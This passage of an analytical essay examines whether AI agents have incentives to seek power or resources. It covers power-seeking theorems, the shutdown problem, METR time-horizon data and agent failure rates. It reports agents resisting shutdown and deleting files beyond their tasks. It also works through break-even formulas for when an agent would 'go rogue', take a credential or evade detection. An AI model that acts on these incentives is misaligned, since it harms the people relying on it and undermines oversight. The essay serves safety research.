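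| States with more long-run patterns open to them tend to have more POWER (Proposition 6.12) | The patterns of states an agent can settle into from one state include a relabelled copy of those from the other | 1 only |
| Optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of long-run patterns (Theorem 6.13) | One set includes a relabelled copy of the other, and neither shares states with the remaining patterns | The limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 |

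Where the first two conditions hold, impatience can produce a tie but cannot reverse the majority. If $\gamma$ is zero and all rewards come from the same distribution, only the next state's reward matters, and each next state is equally likely to be the best one.

POWER need not grow with patience. In one small environment with rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues give shutdown a POWER of 1/2 and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places a POWER of 2/3, whatever $\gamma$ is. A third state has a neighbour where the agent can't stay for two steps in a row. The third state's POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1, because a patient agent gives more weight to later steps and can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step.

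Turner and colleagues say the symmetries required for the first two results are hard to satisfy. The last two apply to many more environments, but only when the agent cares solely about its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so a long detour doesn't lower that average. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so if the agent can settle in several other places, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a larger majority in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In the same small environment, at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown, compared with at least half in the earlier proof.

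POWER changes continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that gains strictly more POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also does so for a very patient agent, one whose $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, though the theorem gives no bound on how close. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their result about which action is optimal in the same way. Their conjecture about accumulating resources when $\gamma$ is near 1 goes further than either result.

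The action that leads to more POWER can also be suboptimal for most reward functions. An appendix gives an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of uniformly distributed reward functions.

### A reward now, or a hub one step away

None of these results sets a price on an investment, but a small example can. (The arithmetic in this example and the later ones is original.) Suppose an agent can take a reward $X$ now, or spend one unpaid step reaching a hub where it can take the best of three other rewards. All four are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If $M$ is the largest of the three, the hub is the better choice when $\gamma M > X$. The chance that $X$ falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number, so

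$$P(\text{hub is optimal}) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma M] = \tfrac{3}{4}\gamma$$

For most reward functions, going to the hub is optimal if $\gamma$ is above 2/3, and taking the immediate reward is optimal if it is below. Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 don't apply here, because no relabelling of states turns "a reward now" into "a reward one step later". Theorem 6.13 covers the long-run version, in which the agent keeps collecting the reward it chose. In that version, going to the hub is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

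The threshold exists because the agent receives no reward on the step to the hub. In Turner and colleagues' model, every state has a reward, including the hub. If the hub's reward is random and the agent then collects its chosen reward forever, the probability that going to the hub is optimal becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$, so the hub is optimal for most reward functions at any $\gamma$ above zero. A discount deters the agent only when it must give up reward to reach the hub.

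The hub can also be further away. If it takes $d$ unpaid steps to reach, the probability is $\tfrac{3}{4}\gamma^d$. Reading $\gamma$ as the chance of surviving each step gives these figures:

| Chance of surviving each step | Hub 1 step away | Hub 10 steps away | Hub 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 26% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 74% | 68% | 27% |
| 99.9% | 75% | 74% | 68% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

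If the distribution of possible goals stays the same, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% changes the most distant hub from a minority choice to a majority choice.

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured the same kind of shift in gridworlds, small mazes made of cells. He computed optimal policies for many random reward functions and used them to calculate the POWER of each cell, at discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99. Every junction in the maze had about the same POWER for a short-sighted agent, but for a far-sighted one POWER was concentrated in a few central cells. The pattern held on a larger grid of 220 cells. One junction was at least ten steps from the far corner and another was within seven steps of every cell, but only the far-sighted agent gained much from being at the second. If reliability lengthens an agent's effective horizon, it may change which resources the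 agent wants as well as how much it wants them. Harris suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for the same few positions, though he draws no firm conclusion from experiments with a single agent.

### When a risk of failure may stand in for gamma

Reading the table's first column as reliability relies on an equivalence that Fedus and colleagues proved, which assumes that the risk of failure is the same whatever the agent does and that the agent earns nothing after a failure. Under these assumptions, the results for $\gamma$ below 1 carry over to an agent that survives each step with probability $x$, with $\gamma x$ in place of $\gamma$. The agent's choices also stay the same if it earns something after a failure, as long as the amount doesn't depend on what it did before. This weaker condition still rules out a credential that outlasts the run.

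The first condition never holds for a protective investment. Suppose the agent collects its chosen reward at every step until it fails, with a 10% chance of failure per step and no other discounting. The hub is then the better choice for 68% of reward functions. If reaching the hub also cuts the risk of failure to 5% per step from then on, the hub is better for 96%. No discount factor can reproduce this, since $\tfrac{3}{4}\gamma$ never exceeds 75%. Investment can also increase the risk. If the agent can reach the hub only by taking a credential, with a 40% chance that someone shuts the agent down, the hub is better for at most 45% of reward functions.

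The limiting result, Theorem 6.13, applies only to agents that never fail. An agent with any fixed chance of failing at each step will eventually fail, so its average reward over an unlimited future is zero under every policy, and the theorem no longer favours one policy over another. Greater reliability brings the agent closer to the limit by moving $\gamma x$ towards 1, but does not remove this problem.

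### A poor model also shortens the useful horizon

Unreliability can shorten foresight without ending any run. A planner chooses actions by predicting their consequences, and if its predictions are poor it may do better not to look far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed a planner that builds its model of the environment from $n$ samples of each transition. Its score uses a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but it may plan with a smaller one, $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss compared with perfect planning is at most

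$$R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}\,\right]$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that are optimal at that $\gamma$ under some possible model. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning. The second is the loss from planning with a faulty model, and it grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

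The bound is easier to read in terms of the effective horizon, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the planner looks. If $H$ is the horizon that matches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ and $c$ is the square root, the expression in brackets is simply

$$(H - h) + 2ch^2$$

which is smallest at $h = 1/(4c)$, or at $H$ if that is shorter. With $H = 100$ and $c = 0.01$, the best horizon is 25 steps. Four times as much data halves $c$ and doubles the best horizon to 50. (The number of possible policies also grows with $\gamma$, so the true increase is somewhat smaller, and the bound is too loose for the exact figures to matter.)

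Jiang and colleagues found in experiments that intermediate discount factors did best and that the best value rose with the amount of data used to build the model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares this to overfitting in statistics, since a long horizon lets the planner choose among more policies, some of which look good only because the model is wrong. Jiang and colleagues had left open whether the number of policies grows smoothly with the discount factor or jumps. The 2018 paper found that it grows gradually, which makes the discount factor a usable control. *POMRL* (2022) extends the analysis to a learner that faces a series of related tasks. It found that the best horizon lengthened with more data per task and with more weight on accurate prior knowledge.

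Recent neural planners show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a fixed model on four control tasks, varying how many steps ahead it planned and re-planning from a real observation after every step. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the model's usual setting of 6 steps.

The measure of accuracy matters, though, because a model that predicts the next step well evidently can't always plan fifty steps ahead. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model whose one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. Versions with better one-step prediction planned better at a short horizon, but at a longer one the two most accurate versions overshot the target and planned worse than a control that acted at random. The versions may also have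 differed in how much context they used, and three versions are too few to separate the explanations.

In the eight-hour task, an agent that badly misjudges what extra compute will be worth in hour seven has reason to give that hour little weight, even if its run is certain to last that long. But the result concerns what a planner should do, and an agent may not follow it. One that keeps a long horizon despite a poor model may invest too much, because its errors make some distant payoffs look better than they are. For most language-model agents the result is an analogy, since they don't plan by searching an explicit model. Still, an agent that came to understand its environment better would probably fail less often and forecast further ahead, and each change would strengthen the case for a productive investment.

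### How much a patient agent would pay to stay on

Shutdown removes all later reward, so a more patient agent has more to lose from it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) asks whether designers can build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even at a loss to themselves. The more patient the agent, the greater the loss it will accept.

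Suppose an agent earns one unit per step for 100 steps, and pressing its shutdown button would cancel everything after the first ten. Preventing the press is worth up to 3.5 units to the agent now if its discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, about 54 if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and about 85 if $\gamma$ is 0.999. If the agent has no other discounting and its risk of failure is the same whether or not it interferes, the same values apply to agents that are 90%, 99% and 99.9% reliable per step. An unreliable agent loses less from being shut down because it would probably have failed soon anyway.

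Designers can't simply make agents impatient, since an impatient agent is poor at long projects. One condition in Thornley's work is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. He has also proposed training agents without complete preferences, so that they have no preference between runs of different lengths. If that worked, greater reliability need not increase how much an agent would give up to stay on.

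### From optimal policies to actual agents

Turner and colleagues' main theorems describe optimal policies in fully observable environments, and they note that trained policies are rarely optimal. An appendix gives an example where this matters. From a starting state, half of an astronomically large set of actions leads to a state with two easily reached outcomes. The other half leads to a state with three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached only by finding one particular action. An optimal agent has more POWER in the second state, but an agent that knows only the easy routes has more in the first. So competence affects an agent's incentive to acquire resources as well as its chance of surviving to use them. An agent that wouldn't know how to use a large compute allocation gains little from having one, even if it is likely to survive.

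Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids discounted rewards because he thinks the theorems assume too much about an agent's goals. He uses finite decision trees with utilities only on final outcomes, and counts a goal as convergent if an agent with randomly generated utilities would be more likely than not to pursue it. He concludes that power is convergent in this sense, but that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power unless we know something about what it ultimately wants.

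The hub has the same difficulty. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it wins for 68% of reward functions if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If they are uniform between 0.9 and 1, it never wins, because no improvement in the final reward makes up for the delay. Tarsney replies that power predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome it likes does at least as well under every goal. An unreliable agent is far from having that ability, because it often fails to carry out its plans. For an ordinary agent with a known assignment, we can also calculate directly whether the compute is worth getting, because we know the goal.

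David Thorstad's objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* are more fundamental. He separates the claim that some means would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue those means. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the rule of law. Greater reliability would make the robbery more likely to succeed but wouldn't change those values. However, the argument about early investment needs much less than the catastrophic pursuit of power that Thorstad criticises. Borrowing an idle compute allocation is closer to wanting to be paid every month, which he readily admits to.

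He also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose the single shutdown state were replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland. If Turner and colleagues accept this, there is an easy way to contain dangerous agents. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same, then counting states no longer tells us what it will do. The same problem appears if the hub's three rewards are always identical. The chance that the hub is optimal then falls to $\gamma/2$, which is less than one half for any agent that discounts. A defender can answer that extra compute opens up options that really do differ, such as a larger analysis or a second set of tests, but whether it does depends on the particular environment and has to be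 checked.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them. A person who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have avoided the many possible value systems that favour robbing her. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to specify good reward functions, but expect that ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking will be hard to find. The theorems' reliance on shuffled values seems to me a real weakness when they are used to predict behaviour. The break-even calculations avoid it because they take one reward function as given, although they too show only what an agent has reason to do.

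Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes other conditions an agent must meet before it has reason to seek power in unintended ways. It must make plans and carry them out coherently, and it must care about consequences far enough ahead for the power to be useful. If a coding task is due in ten minutes, he notes, there may be no time to hack into extra compute and benefit from it. He doubts there is much commercial demand for agents with unlimited time horizons, but expects some tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, to need fairly long ones.

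The incentives must also favour the attempt overall. Carlsmith compares the best option that involves going rogue with the best one that doesn't. The result depends on how much the agent wants the payoff, how much it dislikes the means, how bad a failed attempt would be and how good the ordinary alternative is. Reliability improves the ordinary alternative too, as in the earlier calculation with the credential.

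Let $r$ be the chance that the agent carries out a plan without blundering, and let finishing its task honestly be worth 1. Suppose that a rogue attempt pays $A$ if it succeeds, that the agent escapes detection with probability $c$, and that being caught or blundering costs it $F$. If the agent has no objection to the means, going rogue is better when

$$rcA - (1 - rc)F > r$$

Raising $r$ favours the rogue option only if $c(A+F) > 1$. With an even chance of detection, $A = 4$ and $F = 1$, the agent should go rogue once $r$ exceeds two-thirds. If $A = 2$ instead, it should stay honest even if it never blunders.

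The classic reply is to imagine an AI that could easily take over the world by many different routes. It would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route it didn't object to, so even a modest desire for the payoff might be enough to motivate an attempt. Carlsmith treats this as an extreme case, though a worryingly plausible one if AI progress is very fast. By contrast, an agent deciding whether to borrow a credential for an eight-hour job can be caught, and it has a decent chance of finishing without the credential.

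## How failures build up over a task

The calculations of the discount mostly used a constant hazard rate, and the theorems about power apply one discount factor at every step. Real agents might instead make most of their fatal mistakes early or late in a run, or fail at certain tasks no matter how often they try. An early investment uses resources in the first hours and brings benefits later, so its value depends on when the agent is most likely to fail.

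### Success rates on longer tasks

Most of the evidence comes from comparing an agent's success on tasks of different lengths. When Ord proposed a constant hazard in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was about 0.25. A constant hazard predicts 0.32, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. A constant hazard fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

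Nine months later Ord changed his mind about AI agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis after the exponential:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The scale $s$ sets the overall level of risk and the shape $\kappa$ sets how the risk changes. The hazard is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, declines as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1. Hamilton estimated a shape of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The shape was significantly below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but the shape hardly changed from one generation to the next.

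The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. The third is METR's curve with its slope set to 1.

| Curve | Success at 1 hour | At 16 hours | At 32 hours | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 92% | 25% | 6% | 7 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 82% | 35% | 20% | 25 seconds |
| METR's curve, slope 1 | 89% | 33% | 20% | 5 minutes |

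The first column matters most for early investment. If the Weibull curve described a single run, an agent that spent its first hour getting compute would have an 18% chance of failing in that hour, instead of the 8% implied by the half-life. The hours after that would be safer.

METR's data can't settle which curve is right. Ord notes that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, although the Weibull put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve did. METR's March analysis tried about ten ways of fitting the same results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. When the methods were tested on task families left out of the fitting, METR's curve with one slope shared by all models did best, and the Weibull did about as well as most of the rest. Similarly, *Human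 vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which studied a collection of mathematical puzzles, found that exponential decay and METR's curve ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of comparable size.

A few results can also change the fitted curve substantially. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the better record on easy tasks made the curve steeper. The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The suite also has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

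### Harder tasks can look like riskier hours

A more basic problem with reading a hazard off these curves, which better data of the same kind would not fix, is that they pool tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard with a half-life of one hour, and the other half have a constant hazard with a half-life of 16 hours. An agent that draws a task at random has a 27% chance of failing in the first hour. If it is still going after four hours, it very likely drew one of the easier tasks, and its chance of failing in the next hour is 7%. The hazard seems to have fallen by almost three quarters, even though it is constant on every task.

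Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned it into a proof. If METR's curve has a slope of 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce it exactly. So can a mixture in which the hazard rises during every task. A Weibull fit with a shape below 1 therefore says nothing about whether an agent gets safer as it works. (The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.)

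METR's curve with a slope of exactly 1 is the same as Sozou's survival curve for an uncertain hazard, with an average hazard of $1/h$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. An agent with this curve could have a fixed hazard on each task and be uncertain only about which task it has drawn.

Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a four-hour task should equal the chance of succeeding once at an eight-hour task of the same kind, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises during a task, two short runs are safer than one run of double the length, so a single task with the same chance of success as the two short runs is less than twice as long as each of them. Zhao shows that under a Weibull hazard of shape $k$ it is $2^{1/k}$ times as long.

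The results are evidence against a declining hazard. Zhao found no case in METR's data where the confidence interval lay wholly on the side of a decline. In METR's older set of results, the intervals lay wholly on the side of a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer set, this held for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test using runs launched at different times, and for none of ten when the test used only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao also reports a simpler calculation by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

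These tests assume that attempts at the same task are independent apart from the task's difficulty. If a fault in the shared software makes several attempts fail together, the hazard will appear to rise when it doesn't, and Zhao's check for such shared failures had little power. A task's difficulty might also grow faster than the time a person needs for it. Zhao says that only experiments on the same task at several lengths can distinguish this from a hazard that rises during the run.

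Repeated attempts show that agents' results depend heavily on the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. That figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and the odds of success depended only on how long a task takes humans. GPT-5's results on tasks near its time horizon follow the same pattern.

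Human time still predicts difficulty well across METR's whole task suite. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human times from models' results, found an $R^2$ of 0.81 between the logarithm of human time and a task's estimated difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, although under Ord's model the longer task carries 15 times the risk.

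Chance plays a larger part elsewhere. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each of 107 tasks in operations research. The agent solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time, so on most of the tasks it could do at all, success on a given run was a matter of luck. Consistency also varies between models. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, Gemini had mixed results over three attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, and Astra on only eight. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) treats consistent failure as a lack of ability and mixed results as a lack of reliability. In support, it found that on tasks with mixed results, runs varied more in how closely they followed the standard sequence of tool calls.

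### Errors inside a run

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models on software engineering, work in a computer terminal and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In the first two domains, every step was also labeled correct or incorrect.

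After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Errors were also more likely after a wrong step. In software engineering, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one. In terminal work, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%.

Agents in the two domains differed most in what happened after a mistake. Software agents usually overlooked their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Multiplying the rate of new errors by the chance of not recovering gives a very rough hazard of 0.8% per step in software engineering and 4.3% in terminal work. The error rates differ by less than a factor of two, but the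 hazards differ by a factor of five. This estimate ignores failures that build up without one decisive mistake, which Rahman and colleagues put at about 43% of failed runs. An agent whose environment exposes its errors is therefore far more likely to reach a late benefit than its error rate suggests.

The link between one error and the next may be only partly causal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that hard tasks produce many errors, so errors would cluster in some runs even if none caused another. It reports that edits by a GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that drop may be due to some files being harder to edit.

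If errors do persist, a small model similar to one in the same paper can show their effect on the hazard. A run starts without errors and has a 3% chance of picking one up at each step. Once it has one, each step brings a 5% chance that the error ends the run and some chance that the agent repairs it.

| Chance of repair per step | Hazard after 10 steps | Hazard in the long run | Long-run half-life |
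|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 23 steps |
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 79 steps |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 266 steps |

The hazard is zero at the first step, because an error has to occur before it can do harm. Persistent errors then raise it to a plateau. An agent that never repairs its errors takes dozens of steps to reach the plateau, while one that repairs half of them at each step gets there almost immediately. In this table, better repair also lengthens the half-life more than tenfold, even though the agent makes errors just as often.

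Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, claims that the hazard rises throughout a run. The study tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping a ledger or following a hidden chain of links, and analysed 10,664 runs. Across the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. But this average includes steps that come after an earlier mistake. One wrong balance on a ledger makes every later one wrong, so accuracy would fall even if new mistakes were equally likely at every step. If all runs had the same constant hazard and no agent ever recovered, an accuracy of 0.58 in the first third would drop to about 0.05 in the last. The actual fall is much smaller, probably because the average mixes easy and hard tasks, and strong and weak models. The average can't show whether the hazard rises or falls during a run.

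The hidden chain is better evidence, since it is the same task at several lengths. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of an eight-link chain 87% of the time and of a 16-link chain 13% of the time. A constant hazard predicts 76% for the longer chain. DeepSeek-V3 went from 67% to 27%, while a constant hazard predicts 45%. These are older models, and the published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. The study's projections to real benchmarks are less trustworthy. Mittal puts average reliability at 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on an eight-step task, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

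Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also report that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks sorted by how long a person would need, and attribute the fall to errors that lead to further errors, though they did not measure that link directly. The models' average success rate on long tasks was 50.5%, higher than the roughly 46% that a constant hazard predicts if long tasks take four times as long as short ones. On tasks of over two hours, the average was 52.1%. Some models did fall short of the prediction. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 76% of short tasks and 22% of long ones, against a predicted 33%.

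Their records also show that human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length needed 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The hazard per human hour can therefore fall while the hazard per agent step stays constant or rises, if long tasks contain fewer agent steps per human hour than short ones.

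Khanal and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs at short tasks and 25% at the longest. A simpler explanation than accumulating errors is that the longest tasks are harder from the outset, because a run that fails at the first subtask has had little time to build up errors. Khanal and colleagues instead count the result as evidence that errors lead to more errors.

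Both studies also tested ways of managing an agent's memory, a form of protective investment, and neither method showed a net benefit. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a scratchpad for notes, and on long tasks it lowered or failed to raise the partial-credit score for all ten models. When Mittal cut each agent's history down to a summary and the most recent turns, success fell faster with task length.

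### What remains of the discount when the task decides

The discount is much smaller if failure depends mostly on the task. An agent might succeed on half of all eight-hour tasks because every task has the same constant hazard of failure, with a half-life of eight hours. A second possibility, based on GPT-5's record, is that the agent always completes a third of tasks, never completes another third, and completes half of the rest, which have a constant hazard with an eight-hour half-life. At the extreme, it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others. In all three cases, an outside observer sees only an average success rate of 50%.

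The table covers three investments that each take an hour. The first raises later output under running reward. The second improves the finished result under end-only reward but still leaves eight hours of work. The third is compute that halves the work under end-only reward. The agent can't tell in advance what sort of task it has, and it produces nothing of value on a task it never completes.

| What decides success | Output gain needed, running reward | Improvement needed, end-only reward | Rise in chance of finishing from halving the work |
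|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, equally on every task | 20% | 9% | 15 points |
| A third certain, a third hopeless, a third chance | 17% | 3% | 5 points |
| The task alone | 14% | Any | None |

A flawless agent would need an output gain of 14%, so the bottom row shows no discount, even though the agent fails half the time. Hopeless tasks yield no reward whatever the agent does, so losing an hour on one makes no difference. Only the tasks it can complete affect the decision, and it is reliable on those. Under end-only reward, the incentive to hurry also disappears, because the extra compute no longer prevents chance failures.

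Under running reward, the result depends on how the hopeless tasks fail. Suppose that in each one the agent reaches an obstacle it can't pass after producing two hours' worth of output. It collects the same two units of reward whether or not it first spent an hour on compute, so the required gain in the middle row stays at 17%. But if the run ends two hours after it starts, perhaps because the agent's memory fills up, an hour spent on compute takes up half the run. The required gain then rises to 23%, above the figure for pure chance.

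Hopeless tasks can also give an agent a reason to acquire resources. Faster hardware is of little use to an agent that doesn't know how to solve a problem, but access to a missing database might make the problem solvable. If a credential let the agent always complete one in five of the hopeless tasks, the overall success rate would rise by nearly seven points, a larger gain than from halving the work on every task. This reason doesn't apply if all failures are due to chance, because then no task is hopeless.

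If taking a credential gave it enough compute to halve the work, the agent with an eight-hour half-life would accept up to a 23% chance of being shut down for it. For the agent with a third of each sort of task, the limit is 9%, because a shutdown would also throw away the runs that were certain to succeed. That lower limit assumes the agent doesn't know which sort of task it has. If it knows the task is otherwise hopeless, and the credential has any chance of making the task solvable, the agent loses nothing by trying as long as a shutdown ends only the current run. In these calculations, the incentive for risky acquisition is therefore strongest on tasks that an agent knows it can't otherwise do, and making the agent more reliable on its other tasks would not remove that incentive.

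### When in the run to invest

So far the agent has invested in the first hour or not at all. It could also start work and invest later. Under running reward, let $S(j)$ be its chance of surviving to the end of hour $j$, and let the investment raise every later hour's output by a fraction $g$. Waiting from hour $j$ to the next hour pays when

$$\frac{S(j)}{S(j+1)} - 1 > g$$

The left side depends only on the risk in the coming hour. If the hazard is constant, the left side never changes, so an agent should invest immediately or never. The same holds if the hazard rises, because the risk is only higher later. A declining hazard adds a third case, in which the agent should produce output through the risky early period and invest once the risk has fallen.

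In Sozou's model, where the hazard is uncertain, an agent whose average hazard matches a two-hour half-life requires a gain of 27% from an investment at the start of an eight-hour task. If it survives four hours and still has eight to go, its survival is evidence that the task is easy. Its expected hazard falls to that of a half-life of nearly five hours, and the required gain drops to 21%. The agent should therefore refuse an investment at the start that raises output by 25%, but accept the same investment four hours later, even though its goals and abilities haven't changed. An agent that knew its half-life was two hours would require a gain of 45% both times.

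However, waiting gains little when the investment takes only time. On a 24-hour task with the same uncertain hazard, an investment that raises output by 22% is worth 0.42 units if the agent makes it in the first hour and 0.44 in the second. Waiting matters more when the investment uses up something the agent can't recover if the run fails. Suppose a third of eight-hour tasks are hopeless, the rest are certain to succeed, and the agent learns which kind it has after an hour. Asking for compute takes no time and raises output by a quarter, but it uses up a person's goodwill, which reduces the agent's reward. If the reduction is more than half a unit, the agent should wait an hour before asking, because a third of the time it will learn that the task is hopeless and won't need to ask. If the reduction is between about 1.3 and 1.75 units, asking at the start would be a net loss, but asking after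 an hour is still worthwhile.

When reward comes only at the end of a task, the way the risk of failure changes during the run has a larger effect. In the next table, every agent has a 50% chance of finishing eight hours of work, and only the shape of the Weibull curve differs, taken here to describe the risk over the course of a run.

| Hazard during the run | Output gain needed, running reward | Improvement needed to repay an extra hour, end-only reward | Rise in chance of finishing from halving the work |
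|---|---|---|---|
| Declining (shape 0.6) | 19.4% | 5% | 9 points |
| Constant | 19.9% | 9% | 15 points |
| Rising (shape 1.5) | 19.5% | 14% | 21 points |

Under running reward, the shape of the hazard barely matters. A rising hazard makes the last hours riskier but the early ones safer, and over eight hours the two effects nearly cancel. Under end-only reward, a rising hazard makes lengthening the run more harmful and shortening it more valuable, because the hours added or removed come at the end, where the risk is highest. An agent that becomes less reliable as it goes on should therefore be less willing to spend time on a better dataset and more willing to spend it on faster hardware.

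Neither table shows when agents seek resources. Rahman and colleagues audited their runs for unsafe actions and found 65, none of which the task required. Many came late in long runs, when an agent short of space deleted files or freed other resources so that it could continue. One agent deleted the only copy of a long experiment. An audit of harmful actions would miss an agent that requested more storage in its first minute, so it can't show that acquisition usually comes late. But the agents that ran short of space acted when the shortage was about to stop them, rather than investing early against a shortage they foresaw. By then the benefit was immediate, so unreliability barely discounted it.

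## How the 50% and 80% horizons have moved, and what follows

How much of the discount remains for current agents depends on how far their horizons have grown. The table gives METR's estimates of the 50% and 80% horizons for four Anthropic models, dated by the month METR added each one to its public tracker.

| Added | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
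|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min, or about 4 h | At most 0.19, or 0.25 |

METR has revised some of these early published figures. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, on which it put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. The January figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, so it is probably a little high too.

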